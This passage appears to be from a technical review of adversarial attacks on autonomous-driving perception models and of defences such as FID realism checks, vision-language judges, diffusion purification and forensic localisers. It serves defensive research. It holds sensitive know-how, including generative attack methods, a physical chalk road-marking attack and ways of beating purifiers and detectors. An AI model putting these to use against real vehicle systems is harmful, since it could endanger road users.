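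In *AdvSPADE*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2019) retrained SPADE, an existing generator that turns a label map into a scene, with an extra objective that rewarded scenes a chosen segmentation model labelled wrongly. The attack was white-box and, like the one by Poursaeed and colleagues, took the label map as the correct answer. On Cityscapes, the model's mIoU was 0.62 on ordinary SPADE scenes and 0.01 on the attack's scenes. On ADE20K, a collection of varied scenes with 150 classes, a second model's mIoU fell from 0.403 to 0.011. Shen and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the target model mislabelled more than 95% of an image's pixels. It succeeded on 84.4% of the Cityscapes images and 57.7% of the ADE20K images.

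As evidence that the scenes were still realistic, the paper reports that FID rose only slightly, from 62.9 to 67.3 on Cityscapes and from 33.9 to 53.5 on ADE20K. The second increase is not slight, though older generators scored 73 or more on the same data. Three raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk also judged each image, with the majority deciding. In one test, they correctly judged whether a scene matched a label map for 94.4% of the Cityscapes images and 98.0% of the ADE20K images. In another, they saw an attack scene beside an ordinary SPADE scene and chose the attack scene as the better match for the label map 68.4% of the time on Cityscapes and 75.2% on ADE20K.

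The raters thus favoured the scenes with the worse FID. Neither test included a real photograph, so the results don't support the paper's claim that people cannot distinguish the attack's scenes from natural images. The FID figures are also uncertain. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images, and if Shen and colleagues used it to calculate FID, much of the 62.9 and 67.3 may come from the small sample. Chen's value of 58.6 for real images came from sets of about that size, but the effect is probably smaller on Cityscapes because street scenes are less varied than ImageNet.

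Their measurements cover three of the four combinations of realism and harm.

| Combination | Example | FID | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, harmless | Ordinary SPADE scenes | 62.9 | 0.62 |
| Realistic, harmful | AdvSPADE scenes | 67.3 | 0.01 |
| Unrealistic, harmful | SPADE scenes with strong pixel noise | 248.2 | 0.009 |
| Unrealistic, harmless | Frames with a bright stripe across the sky from a faulty sensor | not measured | not measured |

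A detector with an FID threshold of 100 would flag the noisy scenes but pass the AdvSPADE scenes, which are just as harmful. It might also raise a false alarm over the faulty sensor, even if the model still labelled the road, cars and pedestrians correctly. Faint noise is also hard to detect with FID. When Shen and colleagues changed each pixel of the SPADE scenes by at most one brightness step, the stronger of two standard attacks cut the mIoU to 0.287 but raised the FID by only 1.0.

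The harm also depends on the model. The Cityscapes attack scenes lowered mIoU by 0.61 on the target model, but by only about 0.15 to 0.2 on other segmentation models. The FID was 67.3 in every case because the images were the same.

### FID also has flaws as a measure of realism

Stein and colleagues compared FID with human judgement for 41 generators trained on four image datasets. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in total. Except on CIFAR-10, no common score based on Inception features correlated strongly with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. People usually made this mistake most often with images from diffusion models, yet many of these models had a worse FID than GANs (generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real).

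Images that look like noise can have a better FID than real photographs. Chen started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features were close to those of ImageNet photographs. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for the real photographs. FID uses only the means and covariances of features, so two sets of images that match in both have a true FID of zero, however else they differ.

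Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to minimise FID directly in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. The generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, while real photographs outside the reference set scored 1.68. Yet they note that images from the best generators are still easy to tell apart from real ones.

Both experiments show that someone who controls a whole set of images can optimise its FID, although neither attacked a perception model. An adaptive attacker might optimise FID while also making a perception model err. The AdvSPADE scenes had a low FID even though their attacker had no FID-based detector to evade. An attacker who alters only a few frames can ignore FID.

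Most proposed replacements change the features, the distance or both. Stein and colleagues recommend keeping the formula but taking the features from DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without labels. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) criticises the Inception features, the Gaussian assumption and the number of images FID requires. Its alternative, CMMD, takes features from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions, and replaces the formula with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD compares the average similarity of images within each set with the average similarity between the sets. *Demystifying MMD GANs* had already proposed the Kernel Inception Distance, a version of MMD that keeps the Inception features.

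More recently, Yang and colleagues proposed computing the distance with six feature extractors, dividing each result by the distance for real photographs, and averaging the six ratios. Their best generator scored 1.89, where 1 would match the photographs. Chen's alternative, ZID, combines six measures of similarity and adds a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the images between the two sets to see how often chance gives as high a score. None of 499 shuffles matched the score of the optimised noise, so ZID detected a difference that FID had missed.

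### What better features would change

*TRIG* (2026) reports that most studies of the reliability of such scores criticise the Inception features rather than how the scores compare sets. For a detector, the comparison matters at least as much. Even with DINOv2 or CLIP features, FID would still need thousands of images and give one number for all of them. MMD needs no covariance matrix, but its unbiased version needs at least two images in each set. A simpler version works for one image, but it amounts to the image's average similarity to the real ones, so the defender would again be scoring single images.

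Better features would not stop rare attacks from being diluted in the set either. If a share p of the images is manipulated and the rest match the reference set, the squared MMD is p² times its value for a fully manipulated set, or one ten-thousandth of that value at 1%. Features that separated manipulated images much more clearly could compensate for the dilution in FID. In the one-feature example, a shift of 20 instead of 2 would give an FID of about 1.5 when 1% of the images are manipulated. But with features that good, the defender could flag every image with a value above 10 and would know which frames to distrust.

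A better extractor could remove only one of these problems, the dilution of small regions, and only if it keeps separate features for each part of the image and the defender compares them part by part. Another network that, like Inception, reduces the whole image to a single feature vector might give the segment more weight, but the segment's effect could still be too small to detect among everything else in the frame.

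Even a perfect measure of realism would not reveal whether the perception model is wrong. Song and colleagues define unrestricted adversarial examples to include only images that people find realistic, so every such example would pass.

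## Judging realism one image at a time

A realism check that scores each frame separately avoids two of the problems with FID. It needs no covariance matrix, and clean frames cannot dilute the score of a manipulated one. The check might be a classifier trained on real and generated photographs, or a vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words. The overlap between real and attacked images limits the accuracy of any such check.

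### A ceiling on every detector

The total variation distance, or TV, measures this overlap. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose 30% of real frames and 50% of attacked frames show a long shadow across the road. The gap for this event is 0.2, so TV is at least 0.2. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

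An alarm is also an event. The share of attacked images that a detector flags (its true-positive rate, TPR) can therefore exceed its false-positive rate (FPR) by at most TV, an inequality that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, write as

TPR ≤ FPR + TV

With a total variation distance of 0.2 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of attacks. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate would require a distance of at least 0.89.

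The same inequality limits the AUC. At best, the ROC curve starts at a height of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, at a false-positive rate of 1 − TV. The area under the sloping part is (1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2, and the flat part adds TV. Together they give

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves this bound for machine-written text and notes that it holds for any two distributions. For a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

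Most detectors perform below the upper bound. In the one-feature example used for FID, where the mean is 0 for real images and 2 for manipulated ones, TV is 0.68 and the upper bound on AUC is 0.95. The best possible detector, a threshold on the feature, has an AUC of 0.92. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects 37% of manipulated images, while the upper bound from the inequality is 69%.

*Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) derives a related limit for detectors of generated images. As generated images become more like real ones, a detector can be accurate or robust to small changes, but not both.

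The bound applies to the data the detector receives, and more data can raise TV. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that people who call detection impossible overlook this. A social media account posts many texts, and the TV between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. In the one-feature example, averaging four independent frames raises TV from 0.68 to 0.95. Successive frames from a car show almost the same street, so they raise TV much less than independent frames would. The argument also requires every sample in a set to have the same source. If one frame in a hundred is manipulated, pooling the frames dilutes the attack again. A reading from a second sensor can raise TV without pooling.

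A realism check can also discard useful information. It reduces the image to one score, so its accuracy is limited by the TV between the scores of real and attacked images, which may be far smaller than the TV between the images themselves. Suppose 2% of real frames badly mislead the perception model, and an attacker arranges for the car to encounter only such frames. The TV between real and attacked frames is then 0.98, because 98% of real frames never occur in the attack. But if the misleading frames look as natural as the rest, a realism check does no better than guessing. To use the large TV, a detector would have to identify which frames mislead the model, which is close to determining the right output.

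### A search around real scenes

MIRAGE, by Wang and colleagues, searches for misleading scenes close to real ones. It starts with recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of street scenes from six cameras around a car. A diffusion model trained on driving images turns each frame into a latent code, adds some noise and renders the frame again. The search shifts the codes within a fixed bound so that MapTR, a map-construction model, makes more errors. The generator must follow the true road layout, so the correct map stays the same. Another term in the search favors changes that match a description, such as a wet road. The attacker has white-box access to MapTR but no access to the planner.

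The first goal was to remove road boundaries from the map. Over 100 scenes, MapTR detected an average of 8.14 boundaries in the original frames and 3.44 in those altered by MIRAGE, a drop of 57.7%. A white-box pixel-bounded attack reduced the average to 2.28, and an attack with roadside patches reduced it to 6.58. The second goal was to add false boundaries, also over 100 scenes. MIRAGE raised the average from about 9 to 10.89. The pixel-bounded attack lowered it by 1.82, the opposite of the intended effect, and the patches made almost no difference. The averages don't show whether the extra boundaries appeared where the attacker wanted them.

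Wang and colleagues then ran a path planner on the maps. The path left the road in 52% of scenes when boundaries were removed, and the planner stopped early or moved well off its original path in 33% when false boundaries were added. They also report that the removal attack corrupted 96% of trajectories, but this figure counts any increase in the path's cost. The patches scored 95% by the same measure despite removing few boundaries, so the measure barely distinguishes strong attacks from weak ones.

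These rates come from one generator and one victim model. They also compare attacked frames with the original photographs rather than with frames the generator re-rendered without an attack, so the rendering itself may cause some of the loss. A small test on three scenes suggests this, because MapTR still lost 45.5% of its detections when the search bound was about a sixth of its usual size, compared with 54.5% at the usual bound. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished images on a second driving model, VAD, without using its weights. The removal images moved VAD's planned path by 0.54 m on average, and those from the pixel-bounded and patch attacks moved it by 0.46 m.

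Unmodified photographs cause similar errors. MapTR missed at least one boundary or lane divider in 97.5% of 6,008 ordinary nuScenes samples, mostly through small gaps that did not affect the planner. Wang and colleagues also selected 150 samples with especially bad maps, in three groups of 50. In the worst group, the planned path left the road 28% of the time. Because they chose these samples for their errors, that rate is not an estimate for normal driving, but it does show that an entirely real frame can lead the planner off the road.

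In the last experiment, Wang and colleagues recorded a closed university road with a camera on a car roof, ran MIRAGE on the recording, and had two team members copy the main patterns onto the road in chalk. They copied the rough shape, position and extent but didn't try to match colour or texture. When the car drove past again, MapTR no longer detected the central lane divider, though it still detected both road boundaries. With the digital version, it had detected no road elements. The chalk pattern for the second goal produced a false pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a false boundary on the right.

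Each goal had only one trial, with no control such as a random chalk pattern, and the light changed between recordings. The trials make a physical attack plausible but don't establish a success rate. A check for generated images would not help, because the photograph is genuine. A check for odd-looking roads might still flag the chalk, which is easier to see than the faint textures designed with MIRAGE.

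### Two vision-language models as judges

Wang and colleagues used two open vision-language models, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, to measure how realistic the images were. Each model received one image at a time, with no information about its origin. The model described the scene, named up to three signs that the image was or wasn't realistic, answered yes or no on whether it was realistic, and rated its confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of the 200 images of each kind that each model judged unrealistic.

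| Images | InternVL3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nuScenes frames | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Real frames from the team's own drives | 0% | 0% |
| MIRAGE | 20.1% | 15.6% |
| Pixel-bounded attack | 48.0% | 72.0% |
| Patch attack | 91.5% | 100% |

InternVL3 passed 79.9% of the MIRAGE images as realistic, compared with 96.5% of clean frames. Gemma passed 84.4% and 98.5%. Wang and colleagues call these rates comparable and conclude that judges of this kind would not flag MIRAGE images as attacks. "Comparable" is too strong, because InternVL3 flagged MIRAGE images almost six times as often as clean ones, and Gemma about ten times as often. With 200 images of each kind, these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

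Since TPR ≤ FPR + TV, these gaps imply that the TV between clean and MIRAGE images is at least about 0.17 and 0.14. A better detector could find a larger difference. The gaps may come from the generator rather than the attack, because the judges saw no frames that the generator had rendered without an attack. A signal from the generator would help only against edited files.

The two judges are weak detectors. A yes-or-no check has an AUC of 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2, which is 0.58 for InternVL3 and 0.57 for Gemma. The confidence scores might allow a better threshold, but the paper reports only their averages.

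The two judges also seldom agreed on which images were unrealistic. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was between 0.12 and 0.18 for the kinds of image on which the judges' verdicts varied. Wang and colleagues explain that kappa is misleadingly low when nearly all the answers are the same. This applies to clean frames, but it does not explain the low agreement on images from the pixel-bounded attack, where InternVL3 flagged about half and Gemma nearly three quarters.

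The comparison with pixel noise also needs some care, because that attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, this is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, roughly three times the common limit of 8. The judges commented on speckles and noise, which would be harder to spot at the lower limit. No human raters took part, so the results also don't measure how people would judge the MIRAGE images.

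The detection rates of 15.6% and 20.1% are for attackers who did not try to make their images look realistic to the two judges. Both judges have public weights, so an adaptive attacker could add a judge's answer to the search, as Carlini and Wagner added the detector's score to theirs. Wang and colleagues did not try this.

### Nine false alarms a minute

At ten frames a second, Gemma's false-positive rate of 1.5% means nine false alarms a minute, and InternVL3's 3.5% means 21. On a car with six cameras, as in nuScenes, Gemma would raise 54 a minute if each camera had the same rate.

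If an attacker manipulated ten frames in an hour of driving with one camera, only about one in 350 of Gemma's alarms would be real. Braking at every alarm would make the car unusable, but it would miss the attack if it ignored isolated alarms.

Requiring more than one alarm would help if errors were independent from frame to frame. In that case, a system that checks ten frames each second and reacts only if Gemma flags at least two of them would catch 48% of attacks that last the full second, with about 34 false alarms an hour. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because whatever makes a clean frame look wrong to the model, such as a reflection or dirt on the lens, will probably still be there a tenth of a second later.

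The judges flagged none of the 200 frames from the team's own drives, which included strong shadows and wet roads. This is encouraging, but a judge that wrongly flags 1.5% of clean frames would also pass all 200 about 5% of the time. The sample is large enough to rank attacks by realism but far too small to approve a detector for a car. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises at most one false alarm an hour, a tester would need about 108,000 independent clean frames without a single alarm.

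### Purification and its premise

Purification uses the same idea of realism to repair images rather than flag them. It assumes that an attack moves an image away from the distribution of natural images, and that a generative model can move it back. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure, which adds random noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise.

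If x is the input and ε is random noise with variance 1, the noisy image is

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10 is 100 steps out of 1,000. With the common noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, also use, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. A pixel-bounded attack with a limit of 8/255 changes a value by at most 0.06 on that scale. Its pattern resembles nothing in natural images, so the diffusion model has little reason to restore it.

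A shadow survives more easily. If it darkens 1,000 neighbouring pixels by 0.3, the noise hides the change in any one pixel but averages out to only about 0.01 over the region. The diffusion model can still detect the shadow, and since shadows are common in its training images, it draws the shadow again.

The noise must be strong enough to remove the attack but weak enough to preserve the image's content. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, show a CIFAR-10 image that the classifier correctly labels a dog with 60 steps of noise but a frog with 100. They adjust the noise for each image according to its score norm, the length of the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of clean images. For a single feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the score norm is the distance from 0, so unusual values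 score higher. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the score norm rose with the size of the attack's pixel changes.

The score norm is a realism check for single images and depends on the same premise as purification. If a scene with an added shadow looks typical, its score norm is low, and the method of Sun and colleagues adds less noise to it. This could be the wrong adjustment for a semantic attack, though they tested only pixel changes.

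Wang and colleagues compared DiffPure with two simpler ways of cleaning an image: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The table shows the average number of boundaries MapTR detected per scene. The reference values are the averages for the original frames, 8.14 for the removal attacks and 8.97 for the injection attack.

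| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Median filter | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-bounded, removal | 2.28 | 5.45 | 7.01 | 6.99 |
| Patch, removal | 6.58 | 7.61 | 7.93 | 7.89 |
| MIRAGE, removal | 3.44 | 4.35 | 5.12 | 4.97 |
| MIRAGE, injection | 10.89 | 10.76 | 10.29 | 9.42 |

Recovery is the share of lost detections that a defence brings back. For the pixel-bounded attack, it was 54% with JPEG, 81% with the median filter and 80% with DiffPure. For MIRAGE, it was 19%, 36% and 33%. MIRAGE kept most of its effect even though the attacker had not adapted either attack to the defences. One likely reason is that MIRAGE itself adds noise to a scene, removes it with a diffusion model and searches for changes that survive this process, which is much the same as the one DiffPure uses.

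DiffPure did better on injected boundaries, removing roughly three quarters of them, compared with about a third for the median filter and 7% for JPEG. Wang and colleagues suggest that purification smooths away the artificial lines that MapTR mistakes for boundaries but leaves the shadows and textures that hide real ones. A less favourable explanation is that purification may reduce detections in general, which would look like success when the attack adds boundaries and like failure when it removes them. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the table, because it gives no averages for clean frames after each defence, and a total near 8.97 may include false boundaries and lack real ones.

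These tests covered only defences that clean the image. Wang and colleagues propose checking shadows against the sun's position, comparing successive frames and comparing the camera with lidar or radar, but they did not test whether any of these checks would catch MIRAGE. There is similar evidence that ordinary defences can fail against other generative attacks. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that attack images made with a diffusion model to fool one classifier also mislead others, including some with defences.

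### DiffPure against attackers who know about it

Purification is also weaker against pixel noise than an 80% recovery suggests, because an adaptive attacker can include the purifier in the search. This is difficult because storing every denoising step to compute the gradient of the whole process takes more memory than most graphics processors have, and the random noise changes the output each time. A test attack can therefore fail because its gradients are poor, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

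The original test of DiffPure approximated the gradient with a memory-saving numerical method. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that this test gave a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim compared this method with a more direct one, which imitates the purifier with fewer denoising steps and averages the gradient over 20 random runs. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% under the first method and 46.84% under the second. For GDMP, another diffusion purifier, robust accuracy fell from 75.59% to 24.06% when they replaced a cruder approximation with the more direct method.

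That cruder approximation treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this reasonable for JPEG and simple smoothing, which alter an image only slightly, but wrong for diffusion purifiers, which make large changes even to clean images. It also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the attack into a weaker, more uniform change.

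*Keep It Real* (2025) illustrates how such tests can mislead and how much computation they can require. A first attack on a diffusion purifier used an approximate gradient and left accuracy at 69%, higher than without the attack, so the gradient was useless. A second attack, on a weaker version with nine diffusion steps, began with 64 images that the classifier labelled correctly. After 100 rounds, worst-case accuracy was 14.1%. Random noise accounts for some of the errors, since the classifier occasionally mislabels a purified image even without an attack. This small test occupied two data-centre graphics processors for two days.

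The later paper *ADBM* (2024) concludes that even the improved tests were too weak because they used too few attack steps or random samples, or an incomplete gradient. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenge the premise that purified images follow the natural distribution. They prove that a gradient-based attack on the full system mainly acts on the diffusion model, so that the purifier itself produces misleading images that follow the attacker's distribution.

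*DiffBreak* also criticises tests that purify each attacked image only once. Because the noise is random, an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly needs purification to fail only once. If purification works 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it works ten times in a row only 35% of the time. An attacker who places a physical object in front of a camera gets ten such attempts every second, though a single wrong frame may do no harm if the planner relies on several frames.

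Kassis and colleagues designed an attack on purifiers that makes broad, smooth changes to an image instead of adding fine noise, so it has something in common with an added shadow. *TARO* (2026) used this attack on CIFAR-10 against a version of DiffPure and reduced its robust accuracy to 0.0%. The paper's new purifier held up substantially better, but each of the three trials covered only 64 images, all small photographs of single objects.

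## Finding traces that a generator leaves in a region

A trace check tests whether an image's pixels came from a camera, so it can detect a generated segment that looks realistic enough to pass a realism check. A generated car can look flawless but lack the noise that the camera's sensor and software left in the rest of the frame. It may also contain patterns that only a generator produces. People can't see these differences, but a network can learn to measure them. A localiser measures them at every pixel and outputs a map of the manipulated segment.

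This approach assumes that the attacker changed the image data after the camera recorded the scene, and that the segment still differs from its surroundings.

### Noise, compression and reconstruction

Many localisers start from a noise residual, the faint signal that remains after they suppress the visible content, for instance by subtracting a denoised copy of the image. In an untouched photograph, the residual follows one regular pattern because every pixel went through the same sensor and software. A pasted or generated region interrupts this pattern.

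JPEG compression can also leave evidence of a generated segment. JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies, and rounds the strength of each frequency to a multiple of some step. Suppose the camera used a step of 5 and the attacker's editor saves the altered image with a step of 3. In the untouched part, the old values 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 become 0, 6, 9, 15 and 21, so 3, 12 and 18 hardly ever occur. They do occur in the generated segment, which was compressed only once. A localiser can compare how often each value occurs in different parts of the image and mark the blocks that differ from the rest.

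To use reconstruction error, the defender needs a generator. A generator usually reproduces its own images more accurately than it reproduces photographs. The defender passes the image through the generator and subtracts the result from the original. Pixels with a small difference probably came from that generator or a similar one. The subtraction gives a value for every pixel, but the best-known detectors of this kind reduce those values to a single classification of the whole image.

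### How TruFor builds its map

Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *TruFor*, combine a noise residual with the visible image. Their first network, Noiseprint++, turns a photograph into a noise fingerprint of the same size. They trained it on 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models, cut into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. Two patches should get the same fingerprint if they share a camera model, a position in the frame and an editing history, meaning the same sequence of resizing, compression and brightness changes. Otherwise their fingerprints should differ. For patch i, the training minimises

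−log( Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over matching patches j / Σ e^(−s(i,j)) over all other patches j )

where s(i,j) is the squared distance between two fingerprints. With one matching and one non-matching patch, both at distance 0, the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the non-matching patch moves to a squared distance of 2, the loss drops to 0.13. This stage uses no generated images, so the fingerprint isn't tied to a particular generator.

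A second network receives the photograph and the fingerprint and gives each pixel an anomaly value *a* between 0 and 1. Guillaro and colleagues trained it on manipulated images with known masks. Manipulated pixels are rarer than clean ones, so part of the training loss weighted them five times as heavily.

Clean areas can be anomalous as well, so a further part of the network estimates how far to trust the anomaly map at each pixel. Its training target is

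t = (1 − g)(1 − a) + g · a

where g is 1 for a manipulated pixel and 0 for a clean one. If a clean pixel has an anomaly value of 0.9, t is 0.1, and the network learns to give such pixels low confidence.

Finally, TruFor computes the maximum, minimum, mean and mean square of the anomaly map, giving more weight to high-confidence pixels. It also computes the same four statistics for the confidence map, and a small classifier turns the eight numbers into a score for the whole image. In a test on 1,000 locally edited images, this score had an AUC of 0.996 and an accuracy of 90.5%. The maximum of the anomaly map alone had nearly as high an AUC (0.974) but an accuracy of only 50.5%, because it had no usable threshold.

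The usual measure of a localiser is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pixels that are manipulated) and recall (the share of manipulated pixels that are flagged). If a manipulated segment has 1,000 pixels and the localiser flags 1,000 pixels, 600 of them correctly, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.60, and the IoU is 600/1,400, or 0.43.

TruFor's F1 averaged 0.70 over eight test sets, but was 0.52 on photographs in which the diffusion model GLIDE had filled in a region. On those photographs, it judged whether the whole image had been manipulated with 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary file handling also lowered its F1. On DSO-1, a set of conventional photo composites, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.47 after the images were sent through WhatsApp.

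Speed is another obstacle in a car. TruFor took about 1.2 seconds to process a 3.2-megapixel image on a workstation graphics processor. At that rate, a Cityscapes frame would take nearly 0.8 seconds, but a camera recording ten frames a second allows only 0.1 seconds per frame.

### When the editor re-renders the whole frame

In inpainting, a generator fills a masked region of a photograph, usually following a text prompt. The editor can paste only the new region back into the original, which is called splicing, or keep the generator's entire output. In the second case, the generator has re-rendered every pixel, including those outside the mask. *TGIF* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using a collection of about 75,000 inpainted images. Its successor, *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), has about 272,000 and includes images from the newer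 FLUX.1 generators.

The table gives TruFor's F1 on images in which a generator replaced an object. The last column gives its F1 after further training on re-rendered images from all the open generators in the table.

| Generator | Spliced | Re-rendered | Re-rendered, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | not made | 0.18 | 0.68 |
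| Adobe Firefly | 0.79 | not made | not made |
| FLUX.1 schnell | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| FLUX.1 Fill dev | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

CAT-Net, a localiser that relies on compression history, outperformed TruFor on spliced images with an average F1 of 0.89, but scored only 0.02 on re-rendered ones. Re-rendering replaces the camera noise and old compression across the whole frame with the generator's trace, so the manipulated segment no longer stands out. It also changes the image outside the mask considerably, with a typical error of roughly 6 brightness steps out of 255 for FLUX.1 dev, 11 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 32 for Stable Diffusion XL, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios in *TGIF2*. MIRAGE re-renders entire driving frames, so its images belong to the re-rendered group.

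Further training of TruFor is the closest thing to a 2026 successor, and its results show that re-rendered images still contain some local evidence. MMFusion, a localiser that combines several forensic signals, improved by a similar amount. But the gains depended on the generator. After training only on FLUX.1 images with replaced objects, MMFusion scored 0.89 on FLUX.1 schnell, 0.20 on Stable Diffusion XL and 0.10 on Stable Diffusion 2. An attacker can therefore choose a generator that the defender didn't train on.

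The improved localisers also partly learned to detect objects. Mareen and colleagues had the generators fill random rectangles as well as object masks. After training on object masks alone, MMFusion scored 0.47 on objects altered with Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.17 on rectangles. Training on both kinds raised the score on rectangles to 0.39. In one example, TruFor marked an untouched tennis racket when the altered region was part of a sign in the background. This matters for street scenes because a wet patch of asphalt or an added shadow is more like a random rectangle than a distinct object.

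Edits were only slightly easier to localise in images with higher visual quality scores, with rank correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Looking flawless therefore does not protect an edit from a trace check, although re-rendering often does.

None of these attackers tried to evade the localisers or mislead a perception model. Re-saving an image was enough to make localisation much less accurate. In *TGIF*, JPEG compression at quality 80 reduced CAT-Net's F1 on images spliced with Stable Diffusion 2 from 0.87 to 0.05, and TruFor's from 0.83 to 0.32. WEBP compression at the same quality reduced TruFor's F1 to 0.24. The F1 figures cover only manipulated images, so a defender can't derive a false-positive rate on clean frames from them.

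### Whole-image detectors and small edits

If re-rendering spreads the generator's trace over the frame, a detector that judges the whole frame should benefit. On the re-rendered images in *TGIF2*, the best such detector, PatchCraft, had an average AUC of 0.95. The newer B-Free reached 1.00 on images from the two Stable Diffusion models but only 0.85 to 0.88 on FLUX.1 images with replaced objects. These detectors can't locate the segment, and Mareen and colleagues found that none they tested could detect spliced regions. Compression also weakens many of them. At JPEG quality 80, PatchCraft's AUC on Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 0.98 to 0.66.

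A trace does not prove an attack, because whole-image detectors also react to authentic photographs that someone has only enhanced with a generative model. Enhancement can also hide evidence. In *TGIF2*, generative super-resolution, which adds plausible detail to an image, weakened the traces considerably.

In *Semi-Truths*, Pal, Kruk and colleagues (2024) tested six whole-image detectors on partial edits of different sizes. Their dataset contains about 1.47 million images from six sources, including Cityscapes, that were edited with diffusion models. Three of the detectors labelled almost every image real, while the other three flagged many real images as well as edited ones.

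| Detector | Edited images flagged | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CrossEfficientViT | 30% | 37% |
| UniversalFakeDetect | 87% | 66% |
| DE-FAKE | 71% | 48% |

UniversalFakeDetect caught large edits more often than small ones, DE-FAKE caught edits of all sizes about equally often, and CrossEfficientViT did better on small edits. The CrossEfficientViT result means little, because that detector flagged edited images less often than real ones. Detection rates also depended on the generator. UniversalFakeDetect's rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Kandinsky 2.2 than for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while DE-FAKE's was higher for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

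UniversalFakeDetect caught 67% of the edits that turned vegetation into a tree, but it also flagged almost exactly the same share of real images overall. DE-FAKE caught 85% of these edits. Pal and colleagues suggest combining detectors with different weaknesses, but if the combination flags every image that either detector flags, it will flag at least as many real images as the detector that flags more of them on its own.

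Evidence on localising very small segments is missing. *TGIF* only included objects whose bounding boxes covered more than 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels. This would exclude a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high (4,000 pixels), which is large enough to matter for driving.

### Reconstruction-based detectors under attack

The most thorough test against attackers who adapt concerns reconstruction error. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked three whole-image detectors in a study from April 2026:

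- DIRE runs a diffusion model backwards from the image to noise and then forwards again, and a classifier judges the difference between the image and its reconstruction.
- LaRE² adds noise to the image's latent code once and measures how badly the diffusion model predicts that noise.
- AEROBLADE uses only an autoencoder and applies a threshold to the perceptual difference between the image and its rebuilt version.

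Each of the three detectors had a version for each of four generators (ADM, Stable Diffusion 1.5, VQDM and FLUX), making twelve in total. Each test set had 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 generated images. Without an attack, the detectors were reliable, and DIRE was nearly perfect on images from the generator it had trained on. The white-box attacker knew the detector and its diffusion model, and could change each pixel by up to 8/255. After 100 search steps, accuracy was close to 0% for all twelve, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack caused the detectors to misclassify nearly all the images, both photographs and generated ones.

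Jiang and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recalculates intermediate states instead of storing them, to get around the memory limits that hamper attacks on diffusion purifiers. A defender therefore can't count on the gradient needing too much memory to compute.

In a black-box test, the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator used in training, and prepared the image changes on a different detector. The target detectors' average accuracy was then between 49% and 52%. Random noise of the same size lowered accuracy far less in some cases, leaving DIRE at about 85% on FLUX images. Accuracy under attack was near 50% because the target detectors tended to put every image into one class, so the attack helps generated images pass only if that class is "real". Given pure noise, AEROBLADE classified every image as real, while DIRE trained on ADM images classified every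 image as fake. If attacked images produce the same default verdicts, an attacker's generated frame would pass AEROBLADE but be flagged by that version of DIRE.

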